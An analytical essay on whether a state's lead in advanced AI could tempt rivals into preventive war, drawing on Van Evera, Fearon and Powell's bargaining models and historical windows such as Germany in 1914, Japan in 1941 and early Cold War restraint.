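# Would an AI lead tempt states into preventive war? Historical windows compared with expected AI power shifts

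## What a window is, and when states are said to jump through one

In the study of international security, a window is a period in which a state's strength relative to a rival is falling or about to fall. A government in that position may expect to do better in a war now than in one later, and scholars disagree about how often that expectation leads it to attack. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera dates the term to the 1970s, but the idea is much older. Thucydides thought that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable.

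Researchers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether a government would attack while it still can if it learned that a rival may soon have AI powerful enough to overturn the balance of power between them. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. RAND, an American policy research organisation, also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

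### The basic terms

AGI has no settled definition. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each chose their own in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but most of their definitions include performance at or above the human level, over a general range of tasks, with some degree of autonomy. A system that could both run a software project and plan a military supply route would be a candidate, but even an excellent chess program would not, because it performs only one task.

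The leading state is the one ahead in AI and the trailing state is the one behind. If the United States had AGI and China were two years from it, the United States would lead and China would trail.

A power shift is a change in what two states could each win by fighting, and a change in the size of their forces does not always produce one. In Van Evera's example, the ratio of forces between two states reverses from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can conquer a defender with less than a 2:1 advantage, the reversal matters greatly, because the state that could have conquered its neighbour can now be conquered by it. If an attacker needs 3:1, neither state could conquer the other before or after the reversal, so there is no window. James Fearon makes a related point about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that even a state with a massive AI-driven economic and conventional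 military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

A power shift can open two kinds of window for the declining state. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to gain something by force. The United States had one in the early 1950s, when a huge arms build-up gave it a superiority over the Soviet Union that could not last. A window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to a rival's future attack or coercion. Japan faced one after July 1941, when an American oil embargo left its navy with at most two years of fuel. The same shift can open both if a state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness.

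A state can therefore face a window whether it is behind or ahead in AI. A trailing state may see its vulnerability growing, while a leading state that expects its rival to catch up may see its opportunity closing. This is why Burdette and Demelash can treat the holder of an AGI monopoly as a possible attacker.

A preventive attack is force that a state uses now because it expects fighting or submitting later to be worse. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq as a classic example. A preventive war is a preventive attack that is, or becomes, open war between states, such as the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Including later submission makes these definitions broader than the usage of some historians, who reserve "preventive" for wars that states start from fear of a later attack. Van Evera also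 counts wars that states start to avoid bargaining from weakness. His broader usage suits the AI case better because a rival with overwhelming AI might get what it wanted by threats alone.

A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes the other side is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. People often call an attack preemptive if the threat is days away and preventive if it is years away. Van Evera objects that this distinction obscures the motive. Preemption tempts both adversaries, because each gains by striking first. Prevention tempts only the declining state, which wants war before power shifts further, while the rising state wants to delay it. The remedies also differ, because better warning of an attack makes preemption less tempting but does not reassure a state that fears how powerful its rival will be in five years.

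An attack can have both preemptive and preventive motives. In 1967 Israeli leaders feared an imminent Arab attack, but as Arab armies gathered on their borders, they also thought that each day of waiting would add to their casualties. RAND therefore places preemptive and preventive attacks on a continuum, but notes that international law generally accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually does not accept preventive ones.

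### Four conditions for a jump

The image of states jumping through windows appears as a question in the subtitle of Richard Ned Lebow's article *Windows of opportunity* (1984). Van Evera describes Lebow's view as somewhat sceptical.

Four conditions would make a jump more likely: leaders can measure the coming shift, moving first brings a clear advantage, leaders are confident of success, and they expect to lose little by attacking. No single author lists these four together. They come from several works, some of which treat conditions combined here as separate causes of war.

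Van Evera is the main example. He proposes five hypotheses, under which war is more likely when

- states are falsely optimistic about its outcome;
- the first side to mobilise or attack has the advantage;
- the relative power of states fluctuates sharply;
- resources are cumulative, so that one conquest helps pay for the next;
- conquest is easy.

False optimism, first-move advantages and power shifts each get their own chapter because any of them can occur without the others. Two states with a stable balance of power can both do better by striking first, which is a first-move advantage without a window. A window can also exist without a first-move advantage, if one state is losing power quickly relative to the other but neither would gain from surprise.

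Measurement is an addition to his third hypothesis, based on the reasoning that leaders cannot act on a shift they do not see coming and will hesitate if they cannot judge its size. This reasoning is weaker than it looks. Van Evera thinks secrecy and poor intelligence help to create windows, because a state that cannot see its rival arming responds late and falls behind. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. So bad measurement could hide a real window from leaders who would otherwise have acted, or persuade them of one that does not exist.

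Confidence and low expected losses both come from the false optimism hypothesis, which covers governments that exaggerate their chances of winning and those that underestimate their losses. A leader can be sure of winning and still find the expected losses too great. The losses can be political, as in RAND's example of October 1973, when Israel decided not to preempt an Egyptian attack because the expected political damage outweighed even considerable military advantages.

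Burdette and Demelash apply the idea most directly to AI. In a passage quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), they say that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting rewards for getting there first.

### Developing first and striking first

A first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking before the other side does, is easy to confuse with a first-mover advantage, the gain from developing a technology before a rival does. Israel had a first-strike advantage in 1967, when it destroyed about two-thirds of Egypt's combat aircraft on the first day and lost about a tenth of its own. A state would have a large first-mover advantage if it reached AGI a year early and used it to build better systems faster than anyone else could. Van Evera uses "first-move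 advantage" only for mobilising and attacking, while Burdette and Demelash use "first-mover advantages" for developing and adopting AGI.

The size of the first-mover advantage helps determine how big the power shift will be and how long it will last, but not whether an attack would work. A technology might offer its inventor lasting dominance, giving a rival a strong motive to attack, while the people and computers behind it are too well hidden or too dispersed to hit. Or the computers might be easy to bomb, but the lead they provide would disappear within months anyway.

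Van Evera argues that an exposed target creates a first-strike advantage only if four conditions hold. The attacker must be able to achieve surprise, the surprise must shift the ratio of forces, and the new ratio must change who can conquer or defend, which is the 3:1 problem again. Finally, the political penalty for striking first must not outweigh the military gain, and he thinks it usually does. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, succeeded tactically but roused the American public for the war that destroyed the Japanese empire.

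### The belief that conflict is coming anyway

The four conditions leave out how likely leaders think war is, which may matter as much as any of them. A state that attacks now is certain to suffer the losses of war, while one that waits suffers them only if war comes later. A government that thinks war probably won't come therefore has good reason to wait, even if it would do worse in a later war than in one today. Preventive attack makes most sense to leaders who think conflict with the rival is inevitable. RAND gives this belief equal standing with the military calculation. Its two deciding variables are how certain a state is that its adversary will attack and how much better off it would be by striking first.

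The United States had a window in the early 1950s, but the belief did not take hold. President Eisenhower briefly wondered in September 1953 whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment available. But American officials expected their superiority to give way to parity, not inferiority, and the softening of Soviet policy after Stalin's death reassured some of them that war was not inevitable. They also expected a preventive war to be costly and allies to disapprove. Van Evera counts the absence of war as a failed prediction for his theory and a sign of its limits, though American policy became markedly more belligerent. Because so many reasons for restraint were present at once, we can't tell from this case which of them was decisive.

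Van Evera finds windows less dangerous where states have few conflicts of interest, which suggests that the relationship between two states matters as well as the shift in power between them. An ally of the leading state in AI might fall as far behind as an adversary but have far less to fear from the leader. A declining state may also be able to offset its decline by finding new allies or building up its own strength instead of fighting.

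The window itself affects the belief. A rising state knows that its rival has a reason to attack early and may prepare for an attack, and the declining state then sees the preparations. The window also harms diplomacy, because governments hurry negotiations or run greater risks of war in a crisis, and the declining state doubts that its rival will keep today's promises once it is stronger (the commitment problem). These effects can produce a war that nobody planned as a preventive one, so a low probability of deliberate attack does not by itself mean a low probability of war.

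### Real windows and imagined ones

Van Evera's most important claim for the AI question is that leaders see windows far more often than windows exist. He argues that real windows are few and seldom large, and that a government that wrongly believes it has one acts just as it would if the window were real. He thinks windows, or false perceptions of them, arguably caused nine major wars since 1756, and that many and perhaps most preventive wars ended in disaster for the state that began them. He judges that Germany's window in 1914 was not real, and that Japan's in 1941 was large but still too small to make using force worthwhile.

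Those two verdicts are different in kind. Japan's leaders were right that their position was getting worse, but wrong about what war could do for them. Van Evera judges largely by whether using force left the state better off. He does so knowing how each war ended, which makes the leaders' mistakes look more obvious than they could have looked at the time.

The obvious test of the theory is whether wars are more common where windows are larger and more numerous. He doesn't run that test because collecting the data would take a massive effort. Instead, he looks closely at Japan, Germany and the United States, which he chose partly because the windows their leaders perceived were large or varied a good deal. The cases strongly support the claim that leaders who see a window reason and act differently because of it, but they can't show what share of windows end in war.

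For AI, the distinction means that a state might attack even if AGI would never be as powerful as its enthusiasts expect. Karl Mueller, who led RAND's 2006 study and contributed to the 2025 collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of its actual state. A government that feared its rival was close to being able to disarm a nuclear power with an AI-enabled strike might attack, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's findings that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become, which seems the obvious thing to do, could give them the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely.

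## Why a coming shift in power can make fighting now look rational

A coming shift in power doesn't explain a war on its own, because the two states could make a deal instead. The declining state wants to avoid a bad future, and the rising state wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that such a deal can fail because of a commitment problem. The rising state can't bind itself to the deal, and both sides know in advance that it will do better by demanding new terms once it is stronger.

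### Why states that could bargain may still fight

Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two people can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The same holds for states as long as both expect some cost from war, neither likes all-or-nothing gambles, and they can divide the thing in dispute finely enough.

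If one of two people will be much stronger next year, a fair split today is not enough, because that person can then demand a new one. Some permanent division would still leave both better off than a fight, but someone would have to enforce it, and no authority above states can do that.

This argument holds even if the rising state isn't aggressive and neither side misreads the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state may never expect an attack, but it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

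Fearon also applies the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria couldn't have made Russia keep that promise once it grew stronger. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

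### Deriving the condition for war

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. Each period the rising state makes a demand, which the declining state either accepts or answers with war. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. The result depends on four quantities:

- p1 is the rising state's chance of winning a war now;
- p2 is its chance of winning from the next period onwards;
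- d is the weight that both states put on the next period compared with this one;
- c is the declining state's one-off cost of war.

Each period counts for less than the one before by a factor of d, so the whole stake is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). The derivation then takes four steps.

1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.
2. If it waits, a later war would be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. The rising state will leave it exactly that much and no more, by demanding a share of p2 + (1 − d)c in every period.
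3. The most the rising state can offer today is everything in the current period, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d[(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].
4. War is unavoidable if the first amount is larger than the third. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and cancelling terms gives

d·p2 − p1 > (1 − d)²·c.

This matches the condition in Fearon's article. The condition's left side roughly measures the shift in power. The cost of war counts for little on the right side because it hurts the declining state either way. If the state fights, it bears the cost now, and if it waits, its rival uses the state's fear of that cost to force a worse deal on it.

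If d = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5, the whole stake is worth 10 and war now is worth 5 − c. If p2 = 0.6, war now is better than peace when c is below 4. With c = 2, for example, war is worth 3, while peace is worth at most 2.8, which is 1 today plus 1.8 for a fifth of the stake in every later period.

If p2 = 0.95, the formula gives a limit of 35.5, which can't be right because no rational state would accept a cost of 35.5 to protect a stake worth 10. The error comes from the second step, where the rising state's demand grows with the declining state's cost of war, c. With p2 = 0.95, the demand reaches the whole stake once c is 0.5, and it can't go any higher. Beyond that point, peace is worth 1 to the declining state and war is worth 5 − c, so the true limit is 4, the same as for the much smaller shift. Fearon's formula gives the correct limit only when the shift, p2 − p1, is no larger than 1 − d,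 which is 0.1 here.

A larger shift in power raises the gain from fighting. If war brings losses of 2, it beats peace by only 0.2 when p2 = 0.6, but by 2 when p2 = 0.95. A small error in the leaders' estimates could reverse the first result but not the second. In this model, then, an AI shift could create an unusually wide margin in favour of war, but a state still would not accept unlimited losses.

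### Counting the cost as destruction

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that war destroys a fixed share of everything at stake, whoever wins. In a related model of Fearon's, the damage is a one-time loss. Powell objects that if states care enough about the future, this loss becomes almost nothing compared with an endless stream of benefits.

If war destroys a share k of the stake, the declining state in Powell's version of the preventive war model fights when (1 − k)(1 − p1 + d·p2) is greater than 1. With the same values as before, a shift to p2 = 0.6 leads it to fight only if war destroys less than 3.8 percent of the stake. A shift to 0.95 raises that limit to 26 percent. The first limit is low because Powell lets the declining state make the offers. It therefore keeps what is saved by avoiding war, and the destruction a later war would cause no longer weakens its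 bargaining position.

This better supports the idea that AI could open an unusually large window, because here a bigger shift does raise the losses a state would accept. But even if the rising state went from certain defeat to certain victory, and both states cared about the future almost as much as the present, war would not be worthwhile if it destroyed more than half of the stake.

Doubt about the shift lowers these limits. Suppose the declining state sees a one-in-five chance that p2 will be 0.95 and otherwise expects no change. Its rival's expected chance of winning later is then 0.59. Putting that average into Fearon's condition gives a limit of 3.1, which is correct if neither state knows whether the shift has happened when they next bargain. If they find out before bargaining, the limit is only about 1.4. Using the average would then count the bad case as worse than losing everything,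 but a state that knows it has been overtaken can give in and avoid the cost of war.

| What the declining state expects | Highest one-off cost at which war pays (stake worth 10) | Largest share war can destroy and still pay |
|---|---|---|
| p2 = 0.6 | 4 | 3.8% |
| p2 = 0.95 | 4 | 26% |
| One-in-five chance of 0.95, otherwise no change | 1.4 if the outcome is known before the next demand, 3.1 if not | 3.0% |

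All of these numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real pair of states.

Better information would not always prevent war, though. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Germany while unsure what Hitler wanted. As British leaders grew more certain of his aims, they became less willing to satisfy him. Similarly, a government that had held back from war because it was unsure how far behind it was in AI might become more willing to fight once it knew.

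### Why speed matters

Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict, including coups and long civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting, so the shift has to be fast as well as large. A weak state can offer its rival concessions from what it has today, but if its power jumps before the next round of bargaining, those concessions can't make up for what the rival is about to lose.

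If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.95 in nine equal steps instead of one, and d = 0.9, there is no period in which war is unavoidable, however little war destroys. Each step is small enough for the states to adjust their deal. Much of the case for a dangerous AI window therefore depends on AI changing the balance faster than governments can renegotiate. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, uses Fearon's argument to claim a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, but the commitment problem supports that conclusion only if the shift comes quickly.

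Powell extends the argument to first-strike advantages. A state that keeps negotiating gives its adversary the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Preemption and prevention still involve different motives, as Van Evera insists, but in both cases a state may fight because it can't trust its rival with the power the rival would gain if it waited.

### Where the assumptions may fail

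Fearon assumes that war settles the contest for good, but an attack on a rival's AI programme might only delay the programme. Suppose the delay lasted two periods, after which the attacker would have to give up everything. Even holding the whole stake in both periods would be worth 1.9 to the attacker, compared with the 1 it could get by bargaining. Attacking would be worthwhile only if the losses from fighting were less than 0.9, far below the limit of 4 for a war that ends the contest.

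The model also leaves out the declining state's alternatives to fighting, such as new allies or a build-up of its own. Fearon shows that the rising state can also have good reason to limit its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains. A leading state could do something similar by sharing computing power or access to its best systems.

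Such deals can be hard to make when the thing being traded is a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. A state asked to give up advanced chips might reason the same way. But Powell shows that small concessions with small effects need not lead to war. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, a single concession would have to change the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

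Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state attacks because it expects deterring its rival forever to cost more than trying to remove the threat. An endless AI arms race could create that motive even if neither side ever gained a large lead.

Fearon and Powell mostly treat a state as a single decision-maker. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may favour war because they gain from it while the population bears the losses, and he considers such causes very important in practice. Powell adds that factions within a country may not trust each other to divide power at home, which can lead to a foreign war that a unified state would have avoided. A government might therefore attack even when waiting looks better for the country as a whole.

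Even when the conditions for war hold, we may not be able to predict which crises will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining any particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Could the leading state bind itself?

The rising state's promise would not have to be very generous, but it is difficult to make believable. In the example above, with a war cost of 2, fighting now is worth 3 out of 10 to the declining state, so it would prefer a reliable promise of any permanent share above 30 percent. The rising state could then keep almost 70 percent, more than it could expect from an even war.

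In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might show restraint. They use "trampling" to mean the United States exploiting a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could resist it, to threaten another country's survival. They are unsure whether AI could provide such an advantage, but they think fear of one could be enough to tempt adversaries to attack.

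An ordinary promise would be weak because the reward for breaking it could be enormous. In the model, a penalty deters an aggressive government from breaking its promise only if it is at least as large as the gain from doing so. Damage to the country's reputation is probably too small a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the country at all. Spending money up front to show good intentions doesn't work either. An aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early attack, so it would spend the same amount and break its promise later.

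Intentions can also change if a new president takes office or the prospect of dominance sways the current one. Patell and Guest calculate that a rival will hold back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be four times as bad as war, a rival would tolerate at most a one-in-four chance.

Patell and Guest propose several measures that the United States could begin now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could gain more control over secret weapons programmes and the use of force. They think each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might reassure a rival. Some could also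 backfire, since a rival might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

Their more ambitious ideas try to make trampling costly or impossible:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.
- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that nobody could trick or alter these weapons, and that they made up a large enough part of the American arsenal.
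- A detected first strike could automatically cut the power to important military data centres.

The chip proposal addresses the commitment problem most directly, because it gives someone else the power to punish a breach. But a United States with overwhelming AI might take the chips back by force, or losing them might matter little compared with what it could gain by breaking the agreement. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

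A stronger guarantee would be AI that can't or won't help its owner dominate other countries. Developers don't yet know how to make AI systems reliably refuse requests for that kind of help. Rivals would also have to check that no secret systems existed and that the permitted ones wouldn't help build unrestricted successors. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

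Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Assurances then don't have to remove the danger completely, and they may not have to last if rivals expect to catch up.

In the worked example, a one-in-five chance of the large shift was enough to make war better than peace for the declining state if its losses from fighting were small. If restraint cut its chance of facing that outcome to one in ten, war would be the worse choice however small those losses were. But this assumes that the leading state gives up the entire stake in the current period, which few governments would do. If it offered only an even split, war would still be the better choice with losses of up to about 2.4, so a leading state that wanted to prevent an attack might have to make real concessions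 now as well as promises about the future.

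## What past windows show: a few wars and much restraint

Fearon and Powell show that a large, sudden shift in power can make war the better choice for a declining state. Historians disagree about how often governments in that position have chosen war. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, and Paul Schroeder considers such wars a normal tool of statecraft. But Marc Trachtenberg reports that diplomatic historians have generally treated fears of a worsening military balance as only a marginal cause of war.

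One reason for the disagreement is that a preventive motive is easy to find, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered. Leaders who want a war for other reasons often add that fighting later would be worse. Researchers have also studied windows that closed without a war much less than those that ended in one.

### How many wars began with a window

Van Evera found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed, but his count of nine major wars is a narrower claim. He argues that each of them plausibly needed a window, or the illusion of one, to break out at all. He names ten such wars, and leaving out the Peloponnesian War gives the nine since 1756:

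- the Seven Years' War (1756) and the American Civil War (1861);
- the Russo-Japanese War (1904) and the First World War (1914);
- the German war in Europe and the Soviet attack on Finland (both 1939);
- the Pacific War (1941);
- the fighting between China and the United States in Korea (1950);
- Israel's attack on Egypt (1956).

In some of these cases, the window did harm by leaving too little time for diplomacy, not by prompting a deliberate preventive attack. In 1939 Stalin was in a hurry to get bases in Finland before Germany turned east, and he attacked before the Finns realised that refusing him meant war. In Korea, American forces had to pursue a routed North Korean army before it could regroup, so within twelve days of the landing at Inchon, and before China had conveyed a clear warning, President Truman decided to cross into North Korea.

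In *Windows of opportunity*, Lebow questioned whether states go to war to exploit such windows. In an earlier book, he had found that fear of decline was a major motive for governments that provoked crises and risked war. That finding is compatible with his doubts if decline leads governments to take risks more often than to choose war. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler went further in *The War Ledger* (1980), suggesting that rising states are more likely than declining ones to start a war while power is shifting.

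Jack Levy gave preventive motives a larger role in a 1987 article, which Van Evera describes as the first published discussion of windows as a cause of war. But in *Preventive War*, Levy is wary of calling any war "preventive", because the label suggests that the motive was enough to cause the war, and he can think of no war for which that is true. He treats the motive as one cause among several and asks when it is strongest. His conditions overlap with those of Van Evera and Powell, but he also expects the motive to be stronger if the shift looks permanent or takes the rival past a threshold such as getting nuclear weapons.

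Dale Copeland built a more complete theory in 2000, in which the decline of leading states drives major wars. As Levy summarises it, decline is more dangerous when two powers stand far above the rest. A declining state then has less hope of finding allies strong enough to help, and less reason to worry that a third power will take advantage if the war weakens it.

### Germany in 1914

German leaders could foresee the power shift they feared, because Russia had planned a military build-up for 1914 to 1917. They were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but according to Levy they feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. During the July 1914 crisis, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued that Germany would never again have such a good chance.

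German leaders in 1914 also expected to gain by moving quickly. Germany could mobilise about a month faster than Russia, and its war plan called for a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège on the third day of mobilisation. On 30 July Moltke argued against waiting for talks to finish because, if they failed, Germany would enter the war in the worst possible conditions.

Germany's civilian leaders were less eager. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg thought the window too small to justify starting a war against Russia and France, but large enough to justify crushing Serbia at the risk of such a war. In 1918 he said the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the military's claim that Germany could fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

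Germany's leaders also misjudged the risks of war. The political leaders badly wanted to keep Britain out, but RAND notes that they didn't know the army's mobilisation plan involved violating Belgian neutrality, the act most likely to bring Britain in.

The window affected Russia too. One of its generals, Nicholas Janushkevich, later explained that Russia mobilised early partly because its leaders knew that Germany wanted a war before the Russian arms programme was complete. The case for counting 1914 as a jump is good but complicated, because some German leaders wanted the war while others were only willing to risk it, and because Russia's fear of a preventive attack helped to bring it on.

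### Japan in 1941

Japan's naval planners expected the ratio of their fleet to the American one to fall from 7:10 in late 1941 to 5:10 in 1943 and 3:10 in 1944. They thought Japan had a chance if its fleet was at least half the size of the American one, partly because the war in Europe would tie down many American ships. The United States was building about 900,000 tons of warships, while Japan was building 320,000. With the oil embargo as well, waiting seemed likely to leave Japan helpless.

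Japan also stood to gain by moving at once. Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands and was keeping Britain busy, so the European colonies in Asia were poorly defended. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had reduced the danger of a Soviet attack from the north.

Japanese leaders were not confident of winning. In September 1941 the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, claimed only that Japan had "a chance to win a war" and that the chance was shrinking. Van Evera finds that the top policy group apparently never seriously discussed Japan's prospects against the United States and Britain. In October the army's chief of staff refused to spend four or five days on further study. A week later two ministers asked for one extra day to think, and Prime Minister Hideki Tojo demanded a decision within two days.

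Japan's leaders were afraid of what peace would bring. Tojo feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. He had also warned that the United States would use any agreement to gain strength and then attack. This is an almost pure case of the commitment problem, because a compromise seemed only to delay Japan's defeat.

In a commentary on the Japanese decision, Copeland describes the attack as a desperate choice of the lesser evil. He traces the fear of decline to Depression-era trade restrictions, which threatened to cut Japan off from resources it needed. Levy adds a psychological explanation. People tend to accept more risk when all their options look like losses, and political leaders tend to take excessive risks to keep what they have. He treats Japan as an important exception to the rule that weak states rarely attack stronger rivals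 whose advantage is growing.

Van Evera thinks the Pacific War might never have happened if the two sides had avoided it for a few more months, because Japan's plan assumed that Germany would win in Europe. By the spring of 1942, that looked more doubtful.

### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–54

After 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs and knew the monopoly would end. A small but well-placed group of Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, suggested attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. In 1948 the Air War College concluded that using weapons of mass destruction before the Soviet Union had them appeared to be the only lasting way to make the United States safe.

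Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both approved basic security policies that rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union, Truman in 1950 and Eisenhower in 1955. Truman also had the Air Force remove General Orvil Anderson from his command after Anderson told a reporter he was ready to destroy the Soviet bomb sites. When Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, recommended a strategy that could have led to atomic bombardment of the Soviet Union, Truman called his arguments "bunk".

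The simplest reason for this restraint is that the attack would probably have failed. According to RAND, the United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. At the end of 1946 only 30 bombers could carry them, and many targets would have required one-way flights. Planners chose targets using pre-war maps of Russia and information captured from Germany.

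Official studies were no more encouraging. A committee under General Hubert Harmon reported in May 1949 that an atomic offensive would cause six to eight million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to critically weaken its leaders' control. Another study, presented to Truman in January 1950, estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the bombers would reach their targets and that only 50 to 70 percent would return.

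The United States had the fewest usable bombs while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had an estimated 50 bombs in 1952, and the United States had about 1,000 by the summer of 1953. Despite this advantage, an American first strike that missed a few Soviet weapons could be catastrophic for the United States or its allies.

In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested to Eisenhower that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union could threaten American territory with large numbers of hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower himself had wondered about preventive war in September 1953, worried that an endless contest might cost so much that it would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

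Political objections also mattered. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, called preventive war "worse than nonsense" and thought the world would not tolerate it. During the Korean War, American officials raised the possibility of attacking the Soviet Union, but Britain gave no support. RAND concludes that Eisenhower almost certainly never came close to considering preventive war a reasonable policy.

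Eisenhower was much more willing to preempt an attack than to start a preventive war. In 1956 he told the Joint Chiefs that he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Soviet troops were moving against American forces. This contrast suggests his restraint depended heavily on his uncertainty about whether the Soviet Union would attack.

American policy hardened while the window was open. In 1950 and 1951 the United States planned only a mild response to an attack on Berlin, but by 1952 it planned to respond with general war. Van Evera points out that Soviet policy became more cautious over the same period.

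### Two powers face China's bomb

The United States considered preventive action again in the early 1960s, when China was building its first atomic bomb. President Kennedy took the danger very seriously. In July 1963 he asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested.

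American officials knew that China would test a nuclear bomb, but in late August 1964 intelligence analysts thought the test would probably come after the end of the year. China exploded its bomb on 16 October. The uncertainty about timing mattered less than the small size of the expected shift in power. State Department planners argued that the United States would remain far stronger than a China with a small arsenal, and that the arsenal's effects didn't justify an attack that would bring great political damage and military risks. In September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let the test take place than make an unprovoked attack, though they left open the possibility of acting if war broke out for another reason.

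The Soviet Union may have come closer to attacking China in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver nuclear weapons, so the Soviet advantage was large and likely to shrink. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites.

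The question may have reflected a real plan, or the Soviet Union may have asked it so that the Chinese would hear of it and agree to talks. The two countries' premiers met in September, and border negotiations began in October. There is much less evidence of what Soviet leaders privately expected than there is for the other four cases. They had good reason to fear a long war with a far more populous country, some nuclear retaliation and a hostile American response.

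### Do the four conditions separate war from restraint?

The table compares the five cases. Its entries are judgements, and those for the Soviet Union in 1969 are the least certain.

| Case | Could leaders measure the shift? | Expected gain from moving first | Confidence in success | Expected cost of attacking | Expected result of waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1914 | Largely | High | Fairly high | Serious, but underestimated | Probable defeat in a later war | War |
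| Japan 1941 | Yes, in detail | High at first | Low | High | Helplessness within two years or so | War |
| United States and Soviet Union 1945–54 | Partly | Low early, higher later | Low | High | Loss of superiority, then parity | Restraint |
| United States and China 1961–64 | Partly | Low | Mixed | High compared with the gain | A weaker rival with a few bombs | Restraint |
| Soviet Union and China 1969 | Partly | Moderate | Uncertain | Probably high | A stronger rival, but still behind for years | Restraint |

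The precision of a state's forecasts doesn't distinguish very well between the cases that led to an attack and those that didn't. Japan had the most precise forecasts and attacked. American leaders also knew that their nuclear monopoly would end and that China would get the bomb, although they got the dates wrong, and they didn't attack. Seeing a shift coming may be necessary for a deliberate preventive attack, but it is not enough.

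The expected gain from moving first better explains which windows led to war. German and Japanese leaders both thought that acting quickly would give them a real military advantage, while American officials in the 1940s doubted that bombing could defeat the Soviet Union. The restraint around 1953 is harder to explain this way, because by then American nuclear superiority was large enough that some officers recommended using it.

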